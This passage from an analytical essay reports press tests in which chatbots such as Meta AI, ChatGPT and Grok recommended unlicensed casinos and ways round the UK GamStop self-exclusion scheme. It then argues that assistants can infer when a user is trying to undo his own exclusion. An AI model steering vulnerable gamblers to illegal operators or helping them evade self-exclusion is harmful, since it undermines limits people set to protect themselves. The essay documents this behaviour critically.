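Gambling provides more direct evidence of how assistants treat limits people set for themselves. In the UK, people can block themselves from gambling websites and apps by registering with GamStop, the national online self-exclusion scheme. Like other such registers, it does not cover unlicensed sites.

*AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) reports on tests of seven chatbots in ten European countries by the news organisation Investigate Europe. Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok promoted unlicensed gambling sites and ways of getting round self-exclusion schemes. According to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds*, reporters in a joint test with *The Guardian* got all five chatbots they tried in the UK to recommend illegal operators. Meta AI called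 the restrictions of GamStop, a UK self-exclusion scheme, "a real pain".

The problem may extend beyond those tests. *Dutch Study Finds All 10 AI Assistants Named Unlicensed Casinos* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a test in which a Dutch quality mark for gambling affiliates, businesses that refer players to casinos, put nine questions to ten assistants. Every assistant named at least one casino without a Dutch licence. The test concerned unlicensed sites in general, not specifically people who had excluded themselves. Journalists and an industry body wrote the questions in all of these tests, so the results don't show how many self-excluded gamblers ask assistants for such sites, or how many go on to bet.

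An assistant can't see who is on a self-exclusion register, but it can sometimes infer this from the question. People who have never registered with GamStop have little reason to ask for casinos outside it, apart from reporters and those avoiding other checks. A man who asks for one late at night is probably trying to undo his own earlier request to be excluded. If the assistant names one, he can get around the exclusion immediately. If it declines, other gamblers lose very little, because they can still use the licensed sites. The assistant can also decline without deciding whether his earlier or current wishes should count, because the operators are breaking the law. An assistant rewarded only for widening his options would have no reason to decline, unless its model of his behaviour predicted what he would lose.
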